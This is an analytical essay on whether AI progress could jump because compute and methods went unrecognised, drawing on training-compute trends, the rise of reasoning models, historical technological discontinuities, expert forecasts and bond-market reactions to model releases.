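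If budgets stay the same, a ceiling on training compute that doubles every year is about right. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Compute grew four- to fivefold a year over much the same period, so the compute a dollar bought roughly doubled each year. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, it will take six years to rise from the $5m that Jones estimated for GPT-3 to the $1bn project he thought a technology company could start straight away.

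The formula treats g as fixed, but a profitable model gives its owner more to spend on the next one, and a rush of orders makes chips more expensive. If early success raised g from 2 to 4, fivefold growth would take 21 years to close the slack instead of five. The largest system would grow at the same speed in both cases for the first five years, so outsiders watching it would notice no difference during that time. The formula also assumes that somebody wants to use all the slack, whereas a sensible company stops when the next increase isn't worth its price. Finally, it uses one ceiling for everyone, although Google's is much higher than a start-up's.

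### What slows the builders down

A company newly convinced of the value of more compute can expand very quickly at first by buying a larger share of the chips that factories already make. On Jones's figures, one determined buyer in 2020 could in principle have increased its compute a hundredfold without any increase in chip production. A company that already buys a fifth of all AI chips can grow only fivefold this way. After that it has to wait for more factories, which take years to build. A jump in compute is therefore easiest while AI companies still buy a small share of the chip industry's output.

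When demand surged in 2023, Nvidia's sales to data centres roughly tripled in a year. This was well below the 20-fold growth in the table, even though the industry was rushing to meet demand.

Data centres can go up faster than chip factories. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had taken 122 days to set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis. It used on-site gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. A site that needs a new building and a new grid connection usually takes much longer. Component prices have also risen sharply, so some of the extra money companies spend doesn't buy more computing.

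Developers can also get more compute by running the same chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the training compute of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and about a third of that growth came from longer training runs. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because the developer would be stuck with its original chips and methods while competitors who started later used better ones. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that third, growth falls to a little under threefold a year. Closing a hundredfold slack would then take about 13 years instead of just over five.

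Using more chips has contributed more to the growth in training compute than running them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to using more chips for models among the ten largest of their time, and about 48% for those among the five largest.

Extra chips help only if engineers can make them work together, which was Jones's worry when he imagined connecting 500,000 of them. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024 and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. With ten times as many equally reliable chips, something would fail about every 18 minutes. Engineers therefore have to solve new problems at each scale, some of which they can find only by trying. Google has already had to spread training over multiple clusters of computers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as has OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

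Few people have experience training large models. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the largest costs for models such as GPT-4. A training run a hundred times larger doesn't need a hundred times as many engineers, but a company that has never trained a large model can't hire an experienced team within months unless it takes one from a competitor.

Companies also need chips to run a model after training it. Open Philanthropy's *Takeoff speeds report* points out that an AI able to do half of all cognitive tasks would automate very little if there were only enough chips to run one copy. It expects the supply of chips to be the main limit on how many AIs people can run. Even if one company took up the unused capacity in training overnight, the effects on the economy could still be gradual.

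### From more compute to new abilities

Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, using a hundred times the compute lowers a language model's error by about 21%. If part of the error cannot be removed, because nobody can predict every word another person will write, the 21% applies only to the rest. Even this modest reduction can have a dramatic effect on a particular task.

One reason is that many tasks require several things to go right. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. The table shows four generations of a model whose accuracy on each step improves by the same amount every time.

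| Generation | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.1% |
| Second | 65% | 1% |
| Third | 80% | 11% |
| Fourth | 95% | 60% |

Someone who tests only the whole task will think there was no progress in the first two generations and a breakthrough in the fourth.

The 21% is also an average over all kinds of text. As in Branwen's example of choosing between "he" and "she", a small fall in the average can hide a large improvement on the few words that depend on arithmetic or following an argument.

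Developers train models at widely spaced sizes. A skill may develop steadily over a tenfold range of compute, but if the next model uses a hundred times as much, nobody sees the skill partly developed. GPT-3's ability to add two-digit numbers, which surprised investors in 2020, seems to be an example. This happens more often when the catch-up is fast. If compute grows fivefold a year, people can test two or three intermediate models before it has risen a hundredfold, but if a company uses all the spare capacity in one training run, there are none to test.

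### Training compute kept to its old trend

The training compute of the largest models did not grow faster after ChatGPT's release, as it should have if ChatGPT had ended a long recognition lag in training. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of four to five times a year up to May 2024, close to the fourfold annual growth Epoch AI had measured for 2010 to 2022. *Data on AI Models*, also from Epoch AI, gives 4.4 times a year since 2010 for notable models and attributes most of the growth to increased spending. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates about five times a year, with a likely range of four to six.

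The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. The upper end of Jones's forecast therefore came true after about five years. The largest known run grew about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, slightly slower than the 4.4-fold growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI had to guess how much compute xAI used for reinforcement learning.

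For many years, spending on training has grown faster than chips have improved, as we would expect during a catch-up. But its growth rate barely changed after AlexNet, GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which are supposed to have made people recognise AI's value. This looks more like gradual recognition than a series of sudden realisations.

The ramp can't continue at this rate indefinitely. If the largest run costs $1bn in 2026 and the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $80bn in 2031, more than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Once companies will not raise their budgets further, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. The end of the catch-up would then appear as a downward bend in the curve.

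### The capability index sped up in 2024

Progress in capability accelerated. The best long-run measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the highest score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fitted the scores best when they met at 8 April 2024. The highest score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards.

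The date of the bend is quite uncertain, because only 17 models had set a new record. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random samples of its data, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024. Growth after the bend was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast as before it. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, and its paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend.

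A more basic objection is that equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The statistical model behind the index determines how far apart two scores are, so a bend in the curve may partly reflect that model.

The acceleration also appears in measures other than this index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

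The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there followed a straight line, perhaps because developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions, or because there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. The other three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

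### New methods or the new money?

Epoch AI attributes the faster rise in scores on the index to a change of method. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

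The timing fits this explanation poorly, because the bend in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found the same problem with METR's measure, where the faster trend seemed to begin in February or March 2024 and included several models that don't reason at length. But Epoch AI dates the change in METR's measure to October 2024, which would fit the reasoning models well. Training with human ratings fits worse than reasoning models do, because OpenAI had already used it on InstructGPT in early 2022.

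Part of the puzzle may come from forcing the two trend lines to meet. When o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024, it scored about 5 points more than the earlier trend predicted. Suppose reasoning brought this gain all at once and then raised growth from 6 points a year to 14. Extended backwards, the faster line would meet the slower one seven and a half months earlier, in late January 2024. A method that doesn't allow for a sudden gain would date the change several months too early. Epoch AI later tried separate lines for reasoning models and other models, allowing a gap between them. This approach predicted best on all three measures that had accelerated, but it doesn't explain why some models without reasoning were on METR's faster trend.

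Higher spending is a weaker explanation, because the surge in capital spending began only in 2024, too late for the new data centres to have affected models released that spring. The compute used in the largest training runs also did not grow any faster. But laboratories may have used some of the extra chips that Nvidia sold in 2023 for the experiments that led to the new methods, and companies don't publish enough about their experiments to rule this out. Without the extra spending, the growth of training compute might also have slowed.

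The change in 2024 was gradual after a small jump at the start. The 5-point gain from o1-mini was less than a year of progress at either of Epoch AI's figures for the earlier growth rate.

### Was GPT-3 a jump?

GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, is the hardest case for the view that progress is gradual. Whether it was a jump depends heavily on what you measure.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2's training took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, so GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute. At 4.4-fold growth a year, that increase would take 3.4 years, but OpenAI announced the two models only 15 months apart. GPT-3 was therefore about two years ahead of that trend. Epoch AI assumed 20 passes through GPT-2's training text, but published figures range from 12 to 100, which would put GPT-3 one to two and a half years ahead.

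The lead disappears if you include AI systems that don't work with language. More than two years before GPT-3, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much compute, so GPT-3 was late by that standard.

Arguments about GPT-3 became heated after Yudkowsky and Christiano published their chat in November 2021. One commenter had plotted years of results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. GPT-3's error was lower than the trend predicted, but ordinary progress would have reached the same level within another year or two. Another commenter argued that when a laboratory improves its results by spending more on a predictable trend, any jump comes from the spending rather than the technology.

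Christiano thought GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky expected. He thought it showed that the scaling trends would continue and proved wrong the pessimists who had predicted, on weak grounds, that the trends would break. If so, people who believed in steady trends should have been the least surprised.

Branwen objected that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its score on Penn Treebank. He argued that nothing obvious about an error of 0.80 bits per character explains why a model at that level is useful, while one at 0.90 is mostly useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. People could draw a straight line through the errors, but they couldn't use it to predict when a model would learn new tasks from a few examples, write good programs or hack its way onto the internet. He challenged the other side to name anyone who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in 2018, and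 nobody named one.

He also argued that a smooth trend still needs an explanation. In his account, progress consists of many stacked S-shaped curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Go programs were no longer improving much before AlphaGo, so saying that AlphaGo merely continued the trend leaves out the discovery that kept the trend going.

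Yudkowsky agreed with him. He suspected that somebody could find smooth trends underneath even the end of the world, but doubted that those trends would have helped anyone predict it. Christiano answered that he was willing to predict revenue and benchmark scores as well as error. He asked Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those were the wrong ones, and was sceptical of a view that didn't yield any.

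A model's error is sometimes a better guide to its abilities than Branwen suggested. Another commenter pointed out that when Google tested its chatbot Meena, human ratings for sensible and specific answers rose almost linearly as the model's error fell, though arithmetic ability followed a very different pattern. Revenue is a bad test of either view, because every product's revenue jumps from zero with its first sale.

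Christiano is right about the quantities people had been tracking, and Branwen is right that those quantities gave little warning of what GPT-3 could do. Branwen's objection matters more for safety, where the concern is specific dangerous abilities rather than average scores. But it doesn't show that late recognition made GPT-3 a jump, because if nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, people will be surprised even when spending grows steadily.

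GPT-3 gives a rough idea of what one group can gain by acting on a belief that others don't share. OpenAI spent about $5m on compute and got roughly two years ahead of the trend in language models. If it had spent $500m at the same price, as Jones thought the largest companies could, it would have added another three years of growth. Five years would have been a very large lead in AI, but only half of what AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity.

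### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts surveyed 38 technological trends and found a discontinuity of at least a hundred years in 15 of them. Many of these trends were so short or erratic that a large departure from them means little. Only ten events put a technology clearly more than a century ahead of its previous trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses each of these events, and the last column of the table shows whether disbelief was the obstacle.

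| Event | Likely reason for the jump | Late recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | unclear; the start of a century of rapid growth in height | unknown |
| The steamship Great Eastern | one engineer's ambition | no, people built it too early |
| First transatlantic telegraph | a cable replaced ships | no, several attempts failed |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | a cable replaced ships again | yes, for most of eight years |
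| First non-stop transatlantic flight | aeroplanes reached the necessary range | no |
| George Washington Bridge | a new theory of design and a very busy crossing | unclear |
| Nuclear weapons | new physics and enormous spending | no, the discovery came late |
| Paris Gun | Germany wanted to frighten Paris | no, it wasn't worth building earlier |
| First intercontinental missile | rockets reached the necessary range | no |
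| High-temperature superconductor | a new family of materials | possibly |

The second transatlantic telegraph cable is the only clear case. The first cable failed after about a month in 1858, and the second didn't start working until 1866. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, except in the final year, when the new cable broke and its end sank in the ocean. One businessman, Cyrus Field, kept raising money throughout, and she thinks his persistence may have brought the cable forward by years.

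Late recognition determined when the jump happened but had almost no effect on its size, which came from the difference in speed between a ship and an electric signal. Ships had been getting faster so slowly that the cable was 1,335 years ahead of the trend, and it would have been about as far ahead in 1859.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a more doubtful case. Physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that no material could superconduct at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero. The theory may have discouraged people from looking. But even a physicist who ignored it would not have known which of countless materials to try, so the need for a further discovery explains the delay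 at least as well.

The first Atlantic flight is a useful comparison for AI because steady progress in aeroplanes led to a sudden jump in the speed of crossing the ocean. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but this made no difference to the crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks people could have predicted that jump by watching how quickly rockets were improving. An AI system that is useful only when it can complete a whole job would also become useful suddenly after steady progress, even if everybody had recognised its potential from the start.

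Late recognition therefore clearly contributed to one of the ten events, and possibly to one or two more. This is weak evidence about how often late recognition causes jumps. AI Impacts was searching for jumps, not recognition lags, so it wouldn't have counted a delay that ended in a gradual increase.

The survey somewhat supports Christiano's idea that neglected qualities jump more. AI Impacts separated product features, such as a ship's size, from measures of product performance, which are closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a machine can clean in a day. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features had a jump of a hundred years or more, compared with none of the six in product performance. Grace lists a more direct question as unanswered: whether trends are smoother when people put more effort into them. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had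 no jump of even ten years.

A jump can also begin a period of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by almost 6 degrees a year afterwards.

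## Whether a large gain could still be overlooked

The largest technology companies spent $241bn on capital projects in 2024, yet OpenAI found a large improvement that its rivals hadn't made. That September it released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which do better when they compute for longer before answering. Researchers had known for decades that game-playing programs get much stronger if they compute for longer before each move. If people neglected this familiar idea despite so much spending, Yudkowsky may be right that valuable secrets can remain in a field with heavy investment. But if the idea couldn't work without better models and a new way of training them, people had overlooked much less.

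### Thinking for longer, from games to language

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations before each move, and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so the gain from search equalled more than ten years of earlier progress. Noam Brown, who helped build the poker program Libratus, has said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

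Jones measured this trade-off for the board game Hex in 2021, a year after he wrote about the overhang. A program trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much compute during the game.

Language is harder to search than a board game because a half-finished argument has no score, whereas a Go program can play a position out to find the winner. In October 2021, OpenAI had one model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick the best. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered only once.

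Three months later, Google researchers published a method that took even less effort, chain-of-thought prompting. They showed a model a few examples with the working written out, and the model wrote out its own working. On the same kind of problem, PaLM's success rate rose from 18% to 57% without any further training. Google's Minerva, which produced the MATH score that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters in 2022, combined written working with repeated attempts. It solved 34% of the MATH problems with one attempt at each, and 50% when the researchers took its most common answer from many attempts.

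By the middle of 2022, more than two years before o1-preview came out, anyone who read the research could see that using more compute to answer a question could substitute for using a much larger model.

### Overlooked, or not yet possible?

The early methods had limits. OpenAI's verifier stopped helping after about 400 solutions per problem, because a larger set was more likely to include wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. Reinforcement learning made o1 different. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely.

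This method works only if the model is sometimes right. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts to produce one useful example, while one that succeeds once in ten needs about ten. The method was therefore unworkable with GPT-2 and became practical as ordinary language models improved, which explains part of the delay.

That part had probably arrived by August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Researchers at Stanford and Google had already published a basic version of the training method in March 2022, training a model on its own successful reasoning. In July 2023, Brown announced that he was joining OpenAI and hoped to generalise the methods from poker and other games. That November, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some school mathematics problems, and that some staff thought it could be a breakthrough.

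If OpenAI's work was well under way by late 2023, its recognition lag was little more than a year. For a company that became serious only after seeing o1-preview, the lag was about two years. Both figures are upper limits, because some of that time went on experiments that failed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, it reported that two methods had not worked well enough: the kind of search used by Go-playing programs, and rewarding individual reasoning steps. Rewarding correct final answers was simpler and worked. In one experiment, it raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 16% to 71%.

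DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's extra training at $294,000. That leaves out the failed experiments and the roughly $6m it had spent on the underlying model, but it is still tiny compared with the industry's budgets, so money was clearly not the obstacle. Brown had also announced the general idea publicly, but nobody outside OpenAI knew that a fairly simple version would work.

### A lead of months

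Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other developers quickly built their own. OpenAI didn't publish its training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but DeepSeek still released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, and Google released one in December 2024. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well above the 135.8 of o1-preview, which came out four months earlier. The trend line for the best reasoning models had passed R1's score in mid-November 2024, so DeepSeek was about ten weeks behind that trend.

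The original step would count as a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' method only if it were more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The last record before it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June 2024. The best new score in September was 136.6, from o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day as o1-preview. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini's lead | o1's lead |
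|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| All leading models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Leading models from late 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The slowest trend gives the largest lead, but it looks flat because it starts from GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models when it was released. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. The fastest trend relies on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI says are highly uncertain. The later scores are also estimates, and o1-mini's could plausibly be anywhere from 133 to 138.

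None of this brings the step close to ten years. At 3 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 for a ten-year step, and no model reached that score until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Ten other models set new records in between, so people saw the intermediate levels.

The gain was much larger on some tasks than on the index as a whole. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its previous leading model, solved 12% of the problems in the mathematics competition and o1 solved 74%. Somebody who cared only about competition mathematics could reasonably call that a jump. Epoch AI found "a one-off jump" followed by progress two to three times as fast. It couldn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer answers, because developers adopted both at about the same time.

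The faster progress afterwards looks like a small catch-up. Developers had used very little of their training compute for this kind of reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount many times over without buying more chips. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the rest of the model's training. If that is typical, most of the room to do this was gone within a year of o1-preview, and further increases have to come from using more total training compute.

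### What competition can and can't rule out

Heavy spending makes companies much less likely to overlook a large gain that they could get by spending more. In 2020, a technology company could have spent a hundred times more on a training run without straining its budget. In the year to September 2026, judging by their forecasts, capital spending took about 90% of the cash that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft generated, up from 72% in 2025. These companies can still borrow, but they no longer have the slack that Jones described and can't suddenly multiply their spending by a hundred.

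Competition also limits how long one company can keep a gain to itself. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that each lead typically lasted about seven weeks. Even o1 led for only a little over three months. These figures cover only released models, though, and a company could have a much better one that it hasn't released.

A method that laboratories would copy quickly can still take a long time to discover. Suppose each laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a valuable method in any given year. If ten laboratories search independently, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 89%. If they all follow the same papers and hire from the same small group of people, they may be searching in only two distinct ways, and the chance falls to 36%. Adding an eleventh laboratory that disagrees with the others therefore helps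 much more than giving the ten more money.

Copying can even discourage companies from looking for unusual ideas, because a company that spends years on one and loses its advantage after ten weeks may earn less from it than a company that waited. But laboratories now have enough money to try many cheap ideas in case one works, and $294,000 is well within the budget of a single research team.

If everyone does miss something, the consequences could now be larger. Exploiting Jones's overhang required a board to approve a huge purchase and engineers to wait for the chips, whereas an overlooked method could run on chips that companies already own. In his comments on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano), Yudkowsky imagined researchers who get an exciting internal result and immediately give the system ten times the computing power. In 2021 that might have meant asking for more money,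 but a large laboratory can now do it by postponing other experiments.

It is hard to judge how large an overlooked gain could be. Reasoning models show that a gain worth one to four years of progress went unused for a year or two in a crowded field, but not that one worth 20 years could. A larger gain should be easier to notice, because weak or accidental versions of it would already produce surprising results, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Yudkowsky would answer that some methods give no useful results until they are nearly complete, and a record of gains that people did find can't rule this out.

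### Experts' forecasts

Some of AI's value may remain unrecognised if people with relevant knowledge still expect too little from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey that included LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

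The experts were too pessimistic, but their apparent five-year error amounts to three problems on a test with only 15 hard ones. A score of 14% means solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones.

A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives stronger evidence. It covers the period from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes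 for Anthropic's Mythos. More than 80% of the rise experts expected by December had happened in less than three weeks.

The starting figure was somewhat misleading, because METR hadn't yet published a result for the newest model. The longer forecasts are harder to excuse. The median expert thought models would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that fairly slow rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach eight hours in less than ten months. Experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, though there were few signs of that by then.

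Experts and superforecasters have slightly raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. The institute asked people to rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual ratings moved in both directions, as 15% of the participants raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

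Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the results of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through the website AI Digest, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
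| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The first, second and fifth starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for software repairs was too high. Anyone who asked the right people could therefore have had accurate expectations. But these forecasters were already enthusiastic about AI, and may have been right for that reason.

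Even they badly underestimated revenue. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7bn, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4bn. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19bn, but it grew 4.8-fold. Companies were buying AI faster than some of its strongest believers expected, as would happen if customers had been late to recognise its value. But the products may also have improved enough to be worth buying only in 2025.

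### What bond prices reveal

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. In theory, investors who expect AI to make everyone much richer should save less now, because they expect to need the money less later. Investors who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Lower saving pushes interest rates up, so either belief should raise yields on long-term government bonds.

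Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested this with US government bonds. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

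Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which therefore seemed to be good news about AI progress, and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and the second had no statistically significant effect.

To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the 17 good-news releases, random dates produced such a large fall 0.7% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time with 30 days. For all 30 releases, the figures were 4% and 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is not well established. Thirty releases is also a very small sample. Dropping any single release hardly changed the result, but dropping certain pairs or groups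 of three made it statistically insignificant. One release, GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

The fall in yields is difficult to explain. In the simplest economic model, each release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or made them think an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. If nothing reversed these changes, 30 releases would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe when investors were also investing heavily in AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether investors were becoming more pessimistic about growth. One alternative is that US government bonds became safer because growth from AI would make the government's debts easier to repay. Another is that the gains from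 AI go mostly to rich people, who save much of their income and buy bonds with the savings.

A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept under their own control, but rose around the release of models that anyone could download. This difference fits an explanation based on who gets the profits, but the comparison splits an already small number of events into even smaller groups.

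For recognition lags, the timing of the changes in yields matters more than their direction. Yields began to move 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the models. So at least some bond investors seem to notice new models within weeks. But the study can't show whether they react strongly enough, since yields would move around releases even if investors still greatly undervalued AI. The S&P 500 share index and Nvidia's shares mostly didn't move unusually around the same dates.

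### Spending too much

Companies could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the value of AI capacity. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was running at $30.4bn a year, while the largest technology companies had just spent $416bn on capital projects. The figures are not directly comparable, because the technology companies also use their data centres for advertising, ordinary cloud computing and their own AI products. But the gap gives an idea of how much future growth they are counting on.

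To pay for itself over five years with a 10% return, the roughly $730bn that the four companies expect to spend in 2026 must bring in about $190bn a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Buildings last longer than five years, so the true figure is somewhat lower. If the three AI companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold again, it would reach about $146bn by the end of 2026, and they would still have to pay their own costs from it. Another $1tn of capital spending in 2027 would need a further $260bn or so a year. Revenue growth on that scale would have seemed absurd in 2023, but the 2025 forecasters were wrong because they thought such growth was too fast.

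Customers' gains from AI are hard to measure. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a warning that people can pay for software because it feels productive, so revenue can overstate what AI is worth to them.

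The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed about whether the investment was justified. Some thought high valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without extra staff. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030. That is only about 17% a year, although capital spending rose by 73% in 2025. The experts either expected the boom to fade soon or were underestimating AI again.

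A valuable method can go unnoticed even when companies overspend. Companies that have borrowed heavily to buy chips suited to today's models have a strong reason to keep improving those models and little reason to look for a method that would make the chips less useful.

A crash could also create a new delay in recognising gains. If revenue disappointed investors, boards might cut their budgets and become suspicious of every ambitious claim about AI, as funders did in the 1970s and late 1980s. The data centres would still exist, and computing time would become very cheap. A small group with a good idea could then get far more computing power than it could afford today, but few people with money would want to listen.
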